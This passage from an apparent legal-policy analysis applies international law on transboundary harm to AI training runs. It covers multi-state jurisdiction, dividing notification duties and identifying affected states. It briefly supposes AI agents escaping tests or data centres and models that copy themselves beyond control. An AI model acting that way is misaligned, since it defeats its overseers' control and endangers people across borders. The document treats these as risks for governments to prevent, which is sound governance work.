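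The November rule is therefore better evidence of a disputed claim over the use of the chips than of jurisdiction over the training run. But if the Bureau licensed the Malaysian cluster on condition that the developer submitted its safety tests and stopped the run when told to, the United States would be supervising the training. An official should ask to see the licence conditions before ruling out the United States as a second state of origin.

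### Whether the power to license brings a duty to prevent harm

The argument for a duty starts from the permit requirement in article 6. The United States now requires something very like a permit for large training runs by Chinese companies on American chips abroad. It cannot claim to be unaware of the danger, because its rule mentions weapons of mass destruction and "targeted cyber-disruption". If the United States may block a run to protect itself, Indonesia could fairly ask why the United States should be free to approve one without considering the risk to Indonesia.

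One answer is that having a permit system doesn't make a state the state of origin, because article 6 requires a permit system of a state that already is the state of origin.

A more practical answer is that the argument would penalise states for regulating. If licensing chips brought a duty to assess every run and warn every affected state, a government could escape the duty by repealing its rules, and Taiwan could avoid it by not asking where its chips go. Governments do drop controls. According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule formally removed a Biden-era category for controlling exports of model weights. Legal advice that made regulation riskier would encourage more repeals.

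Supporters of a duty could reply that the duty should depend on a state's power to regulate, whether or not the state uses that power. The Alabama tribunal took a similar approach when it refused to accept inadequate laws as an excuse. This test would remove the incentive to repeal regulations, but it would cover far too many states. The Netherlands could have blocked exports of ASML's machines, and other governments could have blocked shipments of memory chips or specialised chemicals. Each would have to assess a training run it had probably never heard of, and the affected states would find it harder to know which government to ask.

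The argument for a duty is more persuasive when the duty is to share information. Malaysia's trade ministry does not yet have details of data centre operators' customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). An analyst quoted there explains that operators never had to disclose them and that most are bound by confidentiality agreements. Washington might learn from a licence application what Malaysia doesn't know, including the customer's name and the amount of computing power. Passing this on to Malaysia would be the natural response to Johari's request. It would help the state of origin do its work without making the United States a state of origin too.

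### Knowingly aiding another state

A supplier state that is not a state of origin can still break international law by helping another state to break it. The rule is in article 16 of a separate text that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001, on state responsibility for wrongful acts. The supplier state is responsible if three conditions hold:

1. It aids another state that commits an internationally wrongful act.
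2. It knows the circumstances of that act.
3. The act would also be wrongful if the supplier state committed it.

The Commission's commentary adds that the aid must contribute to the act and that the supplier state must intend to facilitate it. Some lawyers dispute the intent requirement because the article itself mentions only knowledge. The article's status as customary law is more secure because the International Court of Justice recognized it in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

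In the invented case, this duty would rarely apply. The developer is a private company, so its mistakes are not automatically wrongful acts of China. Malaysia would commit a wrongful act if it failed to assess a risk it should have recognised, but the American chips used to train the model would not contribute to that failure. It would also be hard to show that the United States intended it. The chip seller is a company too, so the United States itself would normally contribute no more than a licence.

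The result would be different if a Chinese military unit rented the cluster to prepare an unlawful attack on another country's power grid. If the United States knew of the plan and licensed the chips to help it succeed, and the attack took place, article 16 could make the United States responsible. But the target country could bring that complaint only after the attack. Article 16 does not require states to assess a project or warn anyone beforehand.

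### Using influence to prevent harm

The genocide judgment could help affected states in another way. Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Bosnian Muslims at Srebrenica in 1995. The Court did not find Serbia responsible for committing the genocide or for complicity in it, but found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. Serbia had strong political, military and financial links with those forces and made no effort to use them.

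The Court's test fits supplier states well. The Court considered how effectively a state could influence the people likely to commit genocide, given its distance from the events and the strength of its links with those people. The duty began when the state learned, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A state could not excuse inaction by showing that its efforts would have failed, since the efforts of several states together might have worked. On this reasoning, the Netherlands would have little to do, while the United States would have to consider stopping future shipments and Singapore would have to consider giving its company an order.

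There are good reasons not to extend the test to AI. Serbia's duty came from the Genocide Convention, in which states expressly promise to prevent genocide, and the Court read that promise as covering events outside a state's territory. States have made no comparable promise about dangerous training runs. The Court also said it was not setting general rules for every treaty or other norm that requires states to prevent something.

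The facts also differ, because Serbia had close links with the people who carried out the killings, whereas an American chip company may not know who is renting its chips from a Singaporean operator. The Court found a breach only because genocide had occurred, so the judgment is a poor basis for demanding advance warning. An affected state can still cite it to support a polite request that a supplier use its influence. If someone planned to use a model to commit genocide, the Convention would apply directly, and the affected state could make that request as a legal demand.

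### What the United States, Taiwan and Singapore would owe

In the invented case, the November rule would give Washington a veto at several points. A new shipment of chips to the Singaporean company's cluster in Malaysia would need a licence. If the chips were already there, the operator would need a licence before giving the Chinese developer more computing power than the threshold allows. If it was already doing so when the rule took effect, it would have until 17 February to comply. The Bureau might also investigate the original shipment if the developer was using more than half of the data centre's computing power, because it says its older rules already covered that arrangement.

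None of this obliges the United States to assess the training run or notify the affected states under the ILC articles. It must still not knowingly aid another state's wrongful act, and it should tell Malaysia about any serious danger it discovers through licensing. It would be closer to being a second state of origin if its licences began to control how the developer trained and tested the model.

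Taiwan would owe less. The Taiwanese company finished its part when it delivered the chips, perhaps before the developer had planned the run, and Taiwan's own controls would mainly affect later orders. Taiwan would still have the same duty not to knowingly aid a wrongful act. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so an official may have to send questions through a trade office. But non-recognition is not a reason to assume that a government in control of chip factories has no duties.

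**Singapore**'s company, by contrast, takes part in the activity every day. Singapore can claim jurisdiction over that company's work abroad, as China can over the developer's, so it too may be a second state of origin. As with China, this depends on whether Malaysia's territorial claim excludes all others, which is disputable. The case for treating Singapore as a state of origin is weaker than China's in one respect, because the operator does not decide how to train the model and may not know what the model can do.

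Without waiting for lawyers to agree, a careful Singaporean government would order the operator to cooperate with Malaysia's checks on large customers and make sure it could suspend the run as soon as Malaysia told it to. An affected state should write to Singapore as a possible state of origin, but to Washington and Taipei for information and help.

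## Dividing the duty among several states of origin

In the invented case, Malaysia is a state of origin for the training run, and China and Singapore may be too. The International Law Commission addressed such overlaps in one sentence, telling states with concurrent jurisdiction to comply with the articles "individually and, when appropriate, jointly". "Individually" means that no state can wait for the others, so if Malaysia warns nobody, China still has whatever duty it had before. But the Commission didn't explain when joint action is appropriate or how states should organise it.

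The drafters probably had a single state of origin in mind. Their definition of the affected state refers to "the State or States" at risk, but their definition of the state of origin refers only to "the State". This leaves some practical problems:

- **Who assesses the whole run.** Under article 7, a state must base its permit on an assessment of the harm that "that activity" could cause. If this means only the work inside its own borders, no state has to assess the run as a whole.
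- **Who sends the notice.** Three governments might send three different warnings about one model, or each might assume that another will write.
- **What happens when one state refuses.** In its comments on article 4, the Commission said that a state must seek outside help where necessary even if the other states concerned do not. By the same logic, China's refusal to cooperate would not release Malaysia, but Malaysia would still lack China's test results.

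### The Nord Stream pipelines

European governments have handled shared projects under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on assessing the cross-border environmental effects of large projects. The treaty defines the party of origin as the "Party or Parties" with jurisdiction over the proposed activity, so a project can have several states of origin.

Nord Stream, a pair of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany, had five. According to a company statement carried by PortNews, Denmark, Finland, Germany and Sweden were parties of origin because the route crossed their waters. Russia had signed the convention without becoming a party to it, but it agreed to act as a party of origin as far as its own law allowed. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were affected parties only. The procedure went as follows:

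1. Nord Stream, the company building the pipelines, wrote one document describing the project. The five route states used it to notify each other and the four other Baltic states.
2. Officials from all nine countries began consultations in spring 2006. By Nord Stream's count, they had met 15 times before the public consultation opened.
3. The company gave all nine countries the same report on cross-border effects, in nine languages and English. It also prepared a national assessment for each route state.
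4. Public consultation began in March 2009, and the nine governments agreed to finish it in June. According to Nord Stream's *Start of Public Participation Throughout Baltic Sea Region* (2009), people in the route states could comment on both national and cross-border effects, while people in the other four could comment on cross-border effects.
5. In June the officials met again, in Stralsund, and told each other what comments they had received. Nord Stream (2009) described this as the sixteenth meeting of an international working group.
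6. Each route state made its own decision on a permit.

The working group coordinated the procedure, but the company supplied the main documents. That saved the governments a lot of work. It also meant the neighbouring countries depended on a description written by the party that most wanted the permits.

For a later extension, which became Nord Stream 2, the four parties of origin and Russia agreed on notification letters that were identical except for the description of each country's permit procedure, according to the Russian Federation's 2013 *Notification in accordance with Article 3 of the Convention*. They treated all nine Baltic states, including themselves, as affected. If each of the five wrote to the other eight, as Russia did, they sent 40 letters in total.

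In Germany's *Consultation in accordance with Articles 4 and 5 of the Espoo Convention* (2017), two German agencies wrote that Germany, Sweden, Finland and Russia had chosen a common starting point for consultation. They didn't list Denmark, which was also a state of origin, so it seems a joint step need not include every such state.

Under the *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention*, states may divide the tasks among themselves, but the obligation "rests separately" on each party of origin, and each makes its own final decision.

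Langlet's *Nord Stream, the Environment and the Law* describes how Estonia rejected the company's application to survey its waters for the Nord Stream extension. Every route the company then considered ran through Finnish, Swedish and Danish waters instead. This left Estonia as an affected state with no permit to withhold. Malaysia could be in the same position if it refused a training run that then moved to Indonesia.

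The main obstacle to copying this procedure for AI is that it is slow. The first Nord Stream consultation lasted more than three years, while a training run may take weeks. The Espoo guidance recommends that neighbours who often share projects agree in advance on contact points, translation, costs and the use of a joint body. Governments in Southeast Asia could do the same before the next large run. The International Law Commission's commentary on article 5 supports early preparation, because it extends the duty to set up laws and monitoring to states that could foresee becoming involved.

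### Space launches

Space law lets several states share liability for an object while one of them keeps the official record. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, there are four kinds of launching state:

- a state that launches the object
- a state that procures the launch, for instance by paying for it
- a state from whose territory the launch takes place
- a state whose facility the launch uses

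Suppose Kenya pays India to launch a satellite from an Indian spaceport. India is a launching state because it carries out the launch and provides the territory and the facility, and Kenya is one because it procured the launch. The two states then have these duties:

1. They are jointly and severally liable for damage, which means that a country hit by debris can claim its entire loss from either of them.
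2. The one that pays can recover a contribution from the other. They may agree on the shares beforehand, but their agreement does not reduce what the injured country can claim from either.
3. Under the Registration Convention of 1975, they choose one state of registry. That state enters the satellite in its own register and sends the details to the UN Secretary-General. Under the Outer Space Treaty, it also keeps jurisdiction and control over the satellite.

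Kenya would be a sensible state of registry if Kenyan staff controlled the satellite. Choosing Kenya would give other governments one place to send their questions, but India would remain liable. For AI, states could likewise choose one government to speak for them without releasing the others from the duty.

The comparison with space law has limits. Liability begins after the damage, and states may register a satellite after its launch, so neither rule gives other states advance warning. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) also notes that states have accepted liability themselves "essentially in the case of outer space activities". For other hazardous activities, the operator normally pays. A country harmed by a jointly trained model therefore could not assume that it may claim full compensation from whichever host state it prefers.

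### Why the assessment must cover the whole run

Suppose the Chinese developer does half of the training in Malaysia, 30% in Indonesia and 20% in Thailand. The whole run takes 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Each of the three governments requires an assessment for any run above 10²⁶ operations, but counts only the operations performed on its own territory.

| | Malaysia | Indonesia | Thailand | Whole run |
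|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work | 50% | 30% | 20% | 100% |
| Operations | 8 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Above the threshold? | No | No | No | Yes |

No government asks for an assessment, although the run is 60% above the threshold they all use. With this split, the developer could train with almost twice the threshold amount before even Malaysia's share reached the threshold. If it divided the work equally among ten countries, it could use almost ten times the threshold amount without any of them asking for an assessment.

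Lowering the threshold would not solve the problem if each government still assessed only its own part, because a model's abilities are not the sum of what smaller models can do. In a hypothetical case, the finished model might succeed in 40% of tests that simulate an attack on a power grid, while a model trained with Malaysia's share of the computation might succeed in only 2%, and models trained with the Indonesian or Thai shares in none. All three governments could then assess their own shares honestly and still miss the danger.

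With Google DeepMind's distributed method, every group of chips holds a complete copy of the model, so Thailand would do 20% of the work but have the whole model on its territory. If each of the three countries' copies had an independent 1% chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 3%, but a government that assessed only its own data centre would put the risk at 1%.

The EU's Court of Justice has rejected a similar division of building projects. The European Commission's *Guidance on the Application of the Environmental Impact Assessment Procedure* (2013) summarises several of its judgments. In one, the Court warned against splitting a long-distance project into successive short sections. In another, it held that a member state deciding whether a project needs an assessment must consider the part that lies in another member state.

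In the two judgments most useful for AI, the Court said that an assessment must include the environmental effects of using "the end product" of the works, as well as the direct effects of the works themselves. For a training run, the end product is the finished model. The judgments interpret an EU directive and don't bind Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, but they are a good answer to a developer who argues that each government should assess only the building in its own country.

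The European Commission recommends writing a joint report on the whole project before any national reports. For AI, the joint report would cover the model's expected abilities, the release plans and the means of stopping the training run. Each national report could then cover local matters, such as the data centre's security and internet connection.

Thailand can require an assessment of the whole run without its neighbours' agreement. It can count all the computation planned for the run, wherever it takes place, and refuse a permit for its 20% until the developer supplies the assessment. The developer may still go elsewhere, but it cannot cite Thailand's small share as a reason not to provide one.

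### Three ways to divide the duty

**Each state of origin notifies the affected states about its own part of the development.** This requires no agreement between governments, and if one state fails to notify, the others still can. Italy and Austria took a similar approach to the Brenner railway tunnel. According to the European Commission, they carried out two separate assessments because their procedures differed, but they also set up a mixed commission for the cross-border effects.

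Separate notices about an AI training run leave serious gaps unless each one covers the whole run. A country that received only Thailand's notice might think the project was small. Separate notices also multiply the paperwork. If the run endangered 100 other countries, three host states would send 300 notices, and each recipient would have to work out that its three notices concerned the same model.

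**One lead state notifies for all.** It collects the information, sends one notice to each affected state and answers their questions. This avoids most duplication and lets the recipients see the whole risk. But if the lead state does nothing, no affected state gets a warning, and the other governments may have stopped checking because they trusted it to act.

Secrecy is also a problem, because the other states would have to trust the lead with test results and details of their data centres. Tran expects economic and security concerns to push governments towards acting alone in fast-moving crises, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. If each state could remove what it considered sensitive, the notice would contain only what all of them were willing to release. A lead-state agreement should therefore require the notice to list what each government has withheld.

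**The state best able to stop the run takes the lead.** This gives the job to a government that can act if the affected states object. That government will often also have access to the people who know what the model can do, so less of the sensitive material has to cross a border. In a run that uses Google DeepMind's method, this may be the state that hosts the synchroniser, the program that combines the copies of the model.

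Nord Stream shows a weakness of this rule. As Langlet notes, the company monitored and operated the pipelines from a control centre in Zug, Switzerland, which was not among the five states of origin. One government could therefore be able to stop an activity while another has the duty to warn about it. A developer could also move a coordinating program to another country much more easily than a pipeline company could move its control centre, so it could choose a lenient lead state with little difficulty.

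| | Gaps | Duplication | Secrecy | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each state for its part | Large, unless every notice covers the whole run | High | Each government keeps control of its own information | Easy: divide the run into small shares |
| One lead state for all | Severe if the lead does nothing | Low | Other governments must trust the lead | Moderate: place enough work in a lenient state to make it the lead |
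| State best able to stop the run | Severe if it has no duty, or if states disagree about which one it is | Low | Best when the lead already has the test results | Easy if the controls are only software |

A lead state with a backup is better than any of the three on its own. The states of origin would choose a lead before any of them issued a permit, and the lead would send one notice covering the whole run. If it missed an agreed deadline, every other state of origin would have to send its own notice covering the whole run. This is consistent with the word "individually" in the International Law Commission's commentary and reduces the incentive to look for a lenient lead.

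If the governments cannot agree on a lead, the job should go to a state of origin that can stop the entire run without another country's help. If no state can do that, a reasonable default is the host of the largest share, which in the split run would be Malaysia.

Joint liability like that in space law would give the smaller hosts a reason to check the lead's work. Suppose the AI model caused $100 million of damage and the three hosts had agreed to divide any payment by computing share. The injured country could claim the full $100 million from Thailand, which would then have to recover $50 million from Malaysia and $30 million from Indonesia. The hosts would need a treaty to create this liability, and few governments would willingly accept it.

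### Training with many contributors

Decentralised training could involve dozens of possible states of origin, and asking each government to give notice of its own share would not work. If 70 participants in 70 countries did equal work and the threshold applied to each share, a run almost 70 times the threshold would go unreported. Most of the governments would also not know that they had a participant.

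If a training run has a coordinator, the coordinator's home state is usually the best state to lead. A government with authority over a company like Pluralis, which controlled admission to its training run, could require a full assessment, obtain the list of participants and order the company to stop admitting machines. If the admission service ran on servers in that country, the government would also have a territorial claim over the service.

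That government could object that the training happens on other people's machines abroad. The objection has some force, since the articles of the International Law Commission (ILC) give priority to territory. But running the network is also an activity, and without it the contributors' machines would not be training a common model. The ILC took a similar approach to compensation in 2006, when it wrote that whoever is "functionally in command or control" of an activity could be liable. This passage concerns who pays for damage, not who must warn, so it supports the argument only by analogy.

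The coordinator's home state may be unable to undo what has already happened. Closing the Covenant-72B network, for instance, would have left participants with complete copies of the model, and the other states would still have had to deal with the machines on their territory. If someone other than the coordinator controls the payments or the network's software, the lead state should ask that person's government for help.

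If there really is no coordinator, each state remains responsible for the activity it knows about or should have discovered. Perhaps no government can stop the training run, but one may still be able to assess it. With a design like Covenant's, each participant has the complete model, so a state that finds one participant can demand the model and test it. That state should send the first notice and tell the other governments how to recognise participants. With a design like Pluralis's, which gives each contributor only part of the model, several governments would have to cooperate before they could test anything useful.

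A rule that assigns the duty to the first state to find a complete copy of the model gives governments a reason not to look. Their duty to identify hazardous activities weakens that incentive, but a government would have a better excuse for missing a few graphics cards in someone's home than for missing a large cluster.

### The division for the invented case

In the original version of the hypothetical case, all the training happens on one cluster in Malaysia. Malaysia should lead because it is the undisputed state of origin and can stop the entire run by itself.

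| Task | State that should do it | If that state refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Require an assessment of the whole project | Malaysia, before it issues a permit | China and Singapore ask the developer and the operator for one |
| Supply the model's test results | China, through its authority over the developer | Malaysia withholds or suspends the permit |
| Make sure the operator can suspend the customer | Singapore, through its authority over the operator | Malaysia gives the order directly |
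| Notify the affected states about the training | Malaysia | China and Singapore each send a notice if they are states of origin |
| Assess and notify for the saved copy in China | China | Malaysia describes the copy in its own notice |

Malaysia should propose this division to China and Singapore in writing before training starts, and set a date for their replies. If China does not reply, Malaysia should say in its notice that it asked China for the test results and did not receive them, so that the affected states know what is missing and whom to ask.

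The lead should pass from Malaysia to China when the training ends. Once the developer has moved the finished model to China and deleted it from the cluster, Malaysia can no longer stop anyone from using it. China would then be both host and home state, so it should send any later notices. Malaysia should give China its assessment and its list of the governments it has notified.

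## Identifying the affected states before any harm occurs

The lead state has to identify the states that may be affected before it can notify them. A map was enough to do this for the pulp mills on the River Uruguay, but it is much less useful for a model trained in Malaysia, because someone could use the model to attack Chile over the internet as easily as Thailand.

A state is affected if it faces a risk of significant harm, whether or not it borders the state of origin, and any number of states can qualify. Because the test is risk, a state such as Kenya can be affected even if no harm ever occurs there.

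Cloud computing makes it harder to say where the harm would occur. Suppose an escaped agent wipes a Kenyan hospital's records, which a cloud company stores in Ireland, and patients in Kenya miss their treatment as a result. The ILC definition covers harm to people as well as to property, so both Ireland and Kenya can qualify as affected states. An official who checked only where the servers are would leave out Kenya.

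### What "significant" means

The International Law Commission admitted that "significant" is ambiguous and expected governments to decide each case mainly on its facts. The harm must have a real detrimental effect on matters such as human health, industry, property, the environment or agriculture. If an AI agent's probing slows a foreign ministry's website for an hour, the effect is detectable but hardly significant, while a blackout that closes hospitals for a day is clearly significant.

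The Commission also accepted that what counts as significant harm can change as people learn more or come to value something more. A country whose hospitals now depend on a cloud service could reasonably call an outage significant, even if it would have ignored the same outage ten years ago.

The Commission considered the combined effect of the likelihood and size of the harm, an approach it took from a 1990 code on accidental pollution of inland waters. A low probability of disaster can therefore qualify, but a very low probability of merely significant harm does not. Without such a limit, states would have to notify each other about almost everything they do.

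The Commission gave no figures for "low", "very low" or "disastrous". A government has to choose its own figures, and its choice can determine which countries it warns.

### Screening by path to harm

An official can build the list of affected states by asking, for each path to harm in the risk assessment, what a country must have to suffer that harm. For example, an attack on a particular control program can hurt only the countries that depend on that program, but a contagious disease can hurt any country because it requires only people to infect.

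| Path to harm | States exposed | Data to use | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on particular software or infrastructure | States that use it, and states that depend on them | Vendors' customer lists, internet scans, maps of cross-border power and data links | Missing indirect dependence, or equipment that scans cannot detect |
| Malfunction while working for a customer | States where the customers and the people they serve are | The developer's records of accounts and usage by country | Relying on billing addresses, when resellers may serve people elsewhere |
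| Agent that escapes a test | States whose systems the agent could reach | The network connections, tools and passwords available in the test | Assuming the agent will stay on the network the testers chose |
| Engineered pathogen | All states | Population, travel, hospital capacity, vaccine stocks | Treating a remote country as safe |
| Loss of control over a model that can copy itself | All states | Computing capacity and reliance on connected systems | False precision, because there is no record of past events to measure |

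A stolen model doesn't need a separate row in the table, because the exposed states depend on what the thief could do with it. The official should include the states for every path to harm that the model makes possible.

Indirect dependence is easy to miss. Suppose a model can find flaws in a brand of control software that runs the power stations producing 60% of country A's electricity. Country B does not use the software, so it would not appear on the vendor's customer list, but it buys 40% of its electricity from A. If an attack shut down those stations and A cut its exports by the same 60%, B would lose 24% of its supply. After finding the direct users, the official therefore also has to find the states that depend on them.

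The state of origin may also be unable to get the data, because a vendor may refuse to name its customers and governments often keep lists of their critical systems secret. It can instead describe the type of equipment at risk and ask other governments to check whether they have it, since they can question their own power companies and the state of origin cannot.

When the risk is a pathogen or a loss of control, exposure data can help an official decide which states to call first, but it can't rule any state out. For example, a disease might arrive late on an island with one flight a week, and the island might then have no intensive-care beds for the patients.

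Even if the ILC articles do not cover a customer who designs a pathogen, a government that decides to warn other states voluntarily needs the same list of affected states.

### How the choice of measure decides who is notified

Suppose an activity carries a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that would kill one million people, spread evenly across the world's population. Suppose also that one country has 0.1% of that population, about eight million people.

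- If the event occurs, the country loses 0.1% of one million, which is 1,000 people.
- Its *expected loss*, meaning the average over many years, is 1,000 deaths multiplied by 1/1,000, or one death a year.

Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the danger. The table adds a very large country and a very small one.

| Share of world population | Deaths if the event occurs | Expected deaths a year | Yearly risk to each resident |
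|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 170,000 | 170 | About 1 in 8 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | About 1 in 8 million |
| 0.001% | 10 | 0.01 | About 1 in 8 million |

If the state of origin notifies every country with an expected loss of at least ten deaths a year, the country of eight million gets no warning. A country would need 1% of the world's population to reach that threshold, and only about twenty countries are that large. If the threshold is instead 100 deaths when the event occurs, the country of eight million gets a warning and the smallest country does not. A rule based on the risk to each resident would treat all three countries alike, because that risk is the same in each.

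The Commission's phrase "combined effect" does not rule out multiplying probability by harm, but this gives the same result for a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as for a factory whose fumes kill one person every year. The Commission wanted its articles to cover "ultra-hazardous" activities, which rarely cause harm but may cause grave harm when they do. A rule based on expected loss could leave most countries without a warning about such activities.

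Expected loss also depends on a probability that nobody knows. Druzin and colleagues write that most experts who warn of human extinction from AI do not call it likely, but say that the risk is unclear and that governments therefore cannot discount it. Suppose the assessors of the activity in the example can say only that the yearly chance of the event is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000. The expected loss for the country of eight million could then be anything from ten deaths a year to one death a century, while the loss if the event occurs stays at 1,000 deaths. That figure is uncertain too, but to estimate it the official needs to judge only the size of the event, and not also its probability.

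The number of people who would die if the event occurred is therefore the better measure for deciding which states to notify. It must be combined with a minimum probability for the event, because otherwise any imaginable disaster would require notifying the whole world.

A government that wanted to send fewer notices could still argue that 1,000 deaths among eight million people are significant but not disastrous, and that a 1 in 1,000 chance of them is "very low". The ILC definitions do not specify whether the harm must be disastrous for each country separately or for all of them together. Adding the harm together makes more sense, because otherwise an event that killed a million people could leave most of the victims' governments without a warning if the deaths were spread over many countries. This would be the same loophole as letting a developer avoid an assessment by dividing its training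 run among several hosts.

Two of the assumptions in the example would often be wrong. Deaths would not be spread evenly across countries, and one with few hospitals might lose three times its share, or 3,000 people. The danger may also last much longer than the activity the government is assessing. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 comes to about 1% over ten years, so an assessment of only three months of training would leave out most of the risk from a model that people keep using.

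### Whether to notify every state

When a risk extends to every country, each of them meets the ordinary test and the state of origin should notify them all. When only some countries seem exposed, the right course is less obvious. The main argument for still notifying every country is that the state of origin seldom knows enough to choose among them. An unnecessary notice wastes a little of an official's time, which is a smaller harm than leaving an exposed country unable to prepare.

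Under the Institute of International Law's 2025 resolution on areas beyond national jurisdiction, a state that learns of a risk to the environment there must take timely measures to notify "all other States". The Institute describes its duties of prevention as obligations *erga omnes*, owed to the international community as a whole, and lets any state take action over a breach.

The resolution deals with places that belong to no state, where there is no single government to warn. It is a closer comparison for a model that could copy itself around the world than for an attack on Kenya's power grid, where Kenya's government is the obvious one to warn. Even for such a model, it is only an analogy, and governments have good reasons to be wary of it.

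One problem with a general notice is that a state may neglect a duty it owes to all states, because no single state has much reason to enforce it. If Malaysia fails to send Kenya a letter about Kenya's power stations, Kenya has a specific grievance and a reason to pursue it. If Malaysia fails to publish a general notice, some 190 governments share the same small grievance, and each can leave the complaint to the others. Giving every state the right to complain does not solve this, because no state is obliged to use that right. A general notice should therefore supplement individual letters and never replace them.

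Keeping the notice secret is a more serious difficulty. A notice to every government will reach hostile ones and will probably leak. If it names the control software that a model can break into, attackers will know where to look before the power companies have fixed the flaw. The general notice should leave out the name, which should go privately to the vendor and the countries that use the software. Article 14 allows a state to withhold some information, but according to the Commission's commentary the state should still provide, for example, a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. A general notice should contain about that much.

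Small states may also lack the means to reply. A government with no AI specialists cannot judge a hundred pages of test results, however long it has. The state of origin could help by sending a plain summary and letting several small states appoint one regional body to review the full assessment for them. It should not treat silence as agreement. It can still decide once the six months have passed, but it must still weigh the risk to the countries that did not answer.

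Sending too many notices could make them useless. If 20 developers each released four models a year and every release led to a universal notice, each government would receive 80 notices a year and would soon stop reading them. Under article 9, any affected state can also request consultations. If 60 states each wanted a separate one-day meeting, the meetings alone would take 12 working weeks. The state of origin could hold joint sessions instead, and it should reserve universal notices for risks that extend to every state or whose reach it cannot trace.

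On balance, a two-level system is better than either extreme. Every state gets a short description of any such risk, and states known to be exposed also get an individual letter with the details they need to protect themselves.

### Treaties that reach states without naming them

The ILC articles let governments choose how to notify other states, although the Commission assumed that they would normally use diplomatic channels. It expected most activities to concern only a few states. In its commentary on article 12, the Commission suggests that states exchange later information through international organisations when it might affect many of them. Four treaty systems show how this could work.

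| System | Who receives the information | Time limit | What it would solve for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft assessments for Antarctica | All parties, their environmental committee and the public | 90 days for comments; at least 120 days before the next treaty meeting | States could comment before a decision without first proving that they are affected |
| Nuclear accident notices | States that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which informs the rest | "Forthwith" | A warning could reach states that the state of origin had overlooked |
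| Biosafety Clearing-House | All parties | Within 15 days after a decision on domestic use | Governments could see which models others had approved |
| High seas clearing-house | Users of a central information platform | At least six months before anyone collects marine genetic resources | Notice would not depend on the state of origin admitting a danger |

The Antarctic system is the closest to what a state needs before a dangerous training run. Under *Annex I to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, an activity that is likely to have more than a "minor or transitory impact" goes through these steps:

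1. The planning state publishes a draft assessment and sends it to all parties, who have 90 days to comment.
2. It sends the draft to the parties' environmental committee at the same time, at least 120 days before the next treaty meeting.
3. It waits until the meeting has had an opportunity to consider the draft, but this requirement cannot delay the decision for more than 15 months from the date of circulation.
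4. It answers the comments in a final assessment and sends that to all parties at least 60 days before the activity begins.

Even if the final assessment went out on the day of the meeting, and the meeting took place exactly 120 days after circulation, the activity could not start until about 180 days after circulation, which is close to the six months in the ILC articles. A draft that just missed the deadline for one annual meeting would have to wait about 16 months for the next, so the 15-month limit prevents the meeting schedule from delaying a project indefinitely.

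*Introducing the Protocol*, a summary by the environmental coalition ASOC, describes a formal review at a treaty meeting before approval. The annex requires only an opportunity for consideration and gives the other parties no veto. The compromise resembles the one in the ILC articles, except that a party does not have to show that the activity threatens it.

Some of the required contents would suit AI well. The planning state has to identify gaps in its knowledge, consider the cumulative effect of other known activities, and include a non-technical summary. If ten developers each ran a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk, the combined risk would be about 1% a year, which none of their separate assessments would show. An annual meeting would be too slow for AI, so states would need a standing committee that could consider a draft within weeks.

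The Antarctic procedure does not help once something has gone wrong. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets out a much faster one. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another state. The state responsible must immediately notify the IAEA and, either directly or through the IAEA, the states that may be physically affected. The IAEA then immediately informs all parties to the convention, all its own members, any other states that may be affected and the relevant international organisations.

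A state where a nuclear accident occurs does not need a complete list of the affected states, because the IAEA forwards its warning to everyone. The IAEA keeps a list of national contact points, which must be available at all times. The accident state also supplies details of the cause, the likely development and the protective measures, and may give them in confidence. If an AI agent escaped from a data centre, an organisation with the IAEA's role could alert governments while the developer was still working out which networks the agent had entered.

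A state with no nuclear activities can also ask the IAEA to study how to set up radiation monitoring if it borders a state that has an active nuclear programme but has not joined the convention. A similar service for AI could help small governments watch for attacks on their own networks. But the convention applies only once an accident has happened and has no provision for consulting other states before anyone builds a reactor, so copying it alone would leave out the most useful warning.

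A clearing-house works more like a public register. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a party that approves a genetically modified crop for domestic use must inform all other parties through the Biosafety Clearing-House within 15 days if the crop may cross borders for use as food or animal feed, or for processing. It must also send written copies to parties that have told the secretariat they cannot access the system, and make the applicant legally responsible for the accuracy of the information it provides. A similar rule for AI would penalize a developer that gave its government false test results.

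The notice comes after the decision, so other parties cannot influence the approval. They can still decide whether to allow imports, even when the science is uncertain. A developing country without its own rules may declare that it will decide on a first import after a risk assessment, within a predictable period of up to 270 days. If it fails to announce a decision in that time, its silence implies neither consent nor refusal. States could use similar rules for a model that a company offers as an online service, because a government can restrict the service at home. The rules would be much less useful for published weights, which people can copy within hours.

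The 15-day rule also does not apply to field trials. Copying that exception for AI would be a mistake, because an agent can escape during an internal test. The protocol's separate rule for accidental releases suits AI better. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a party must notify affected and potentially affected states, as well as the clearing-house, as soon as it knows of a release that may cross a border and is likely to do significant harm.

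Every system of this kind needs someone to receive the notices. In a decision on compliance, the parties to the biosafety protocol had to remind each other of their duty to name a national focal point and a competent authority (Convention on Biological Diversity). The system also needs the relevant states to join. The United States, where many frontier developers are based, has not joined the protocol, and an AI clearing-house without it would lack much of the information governments most want.

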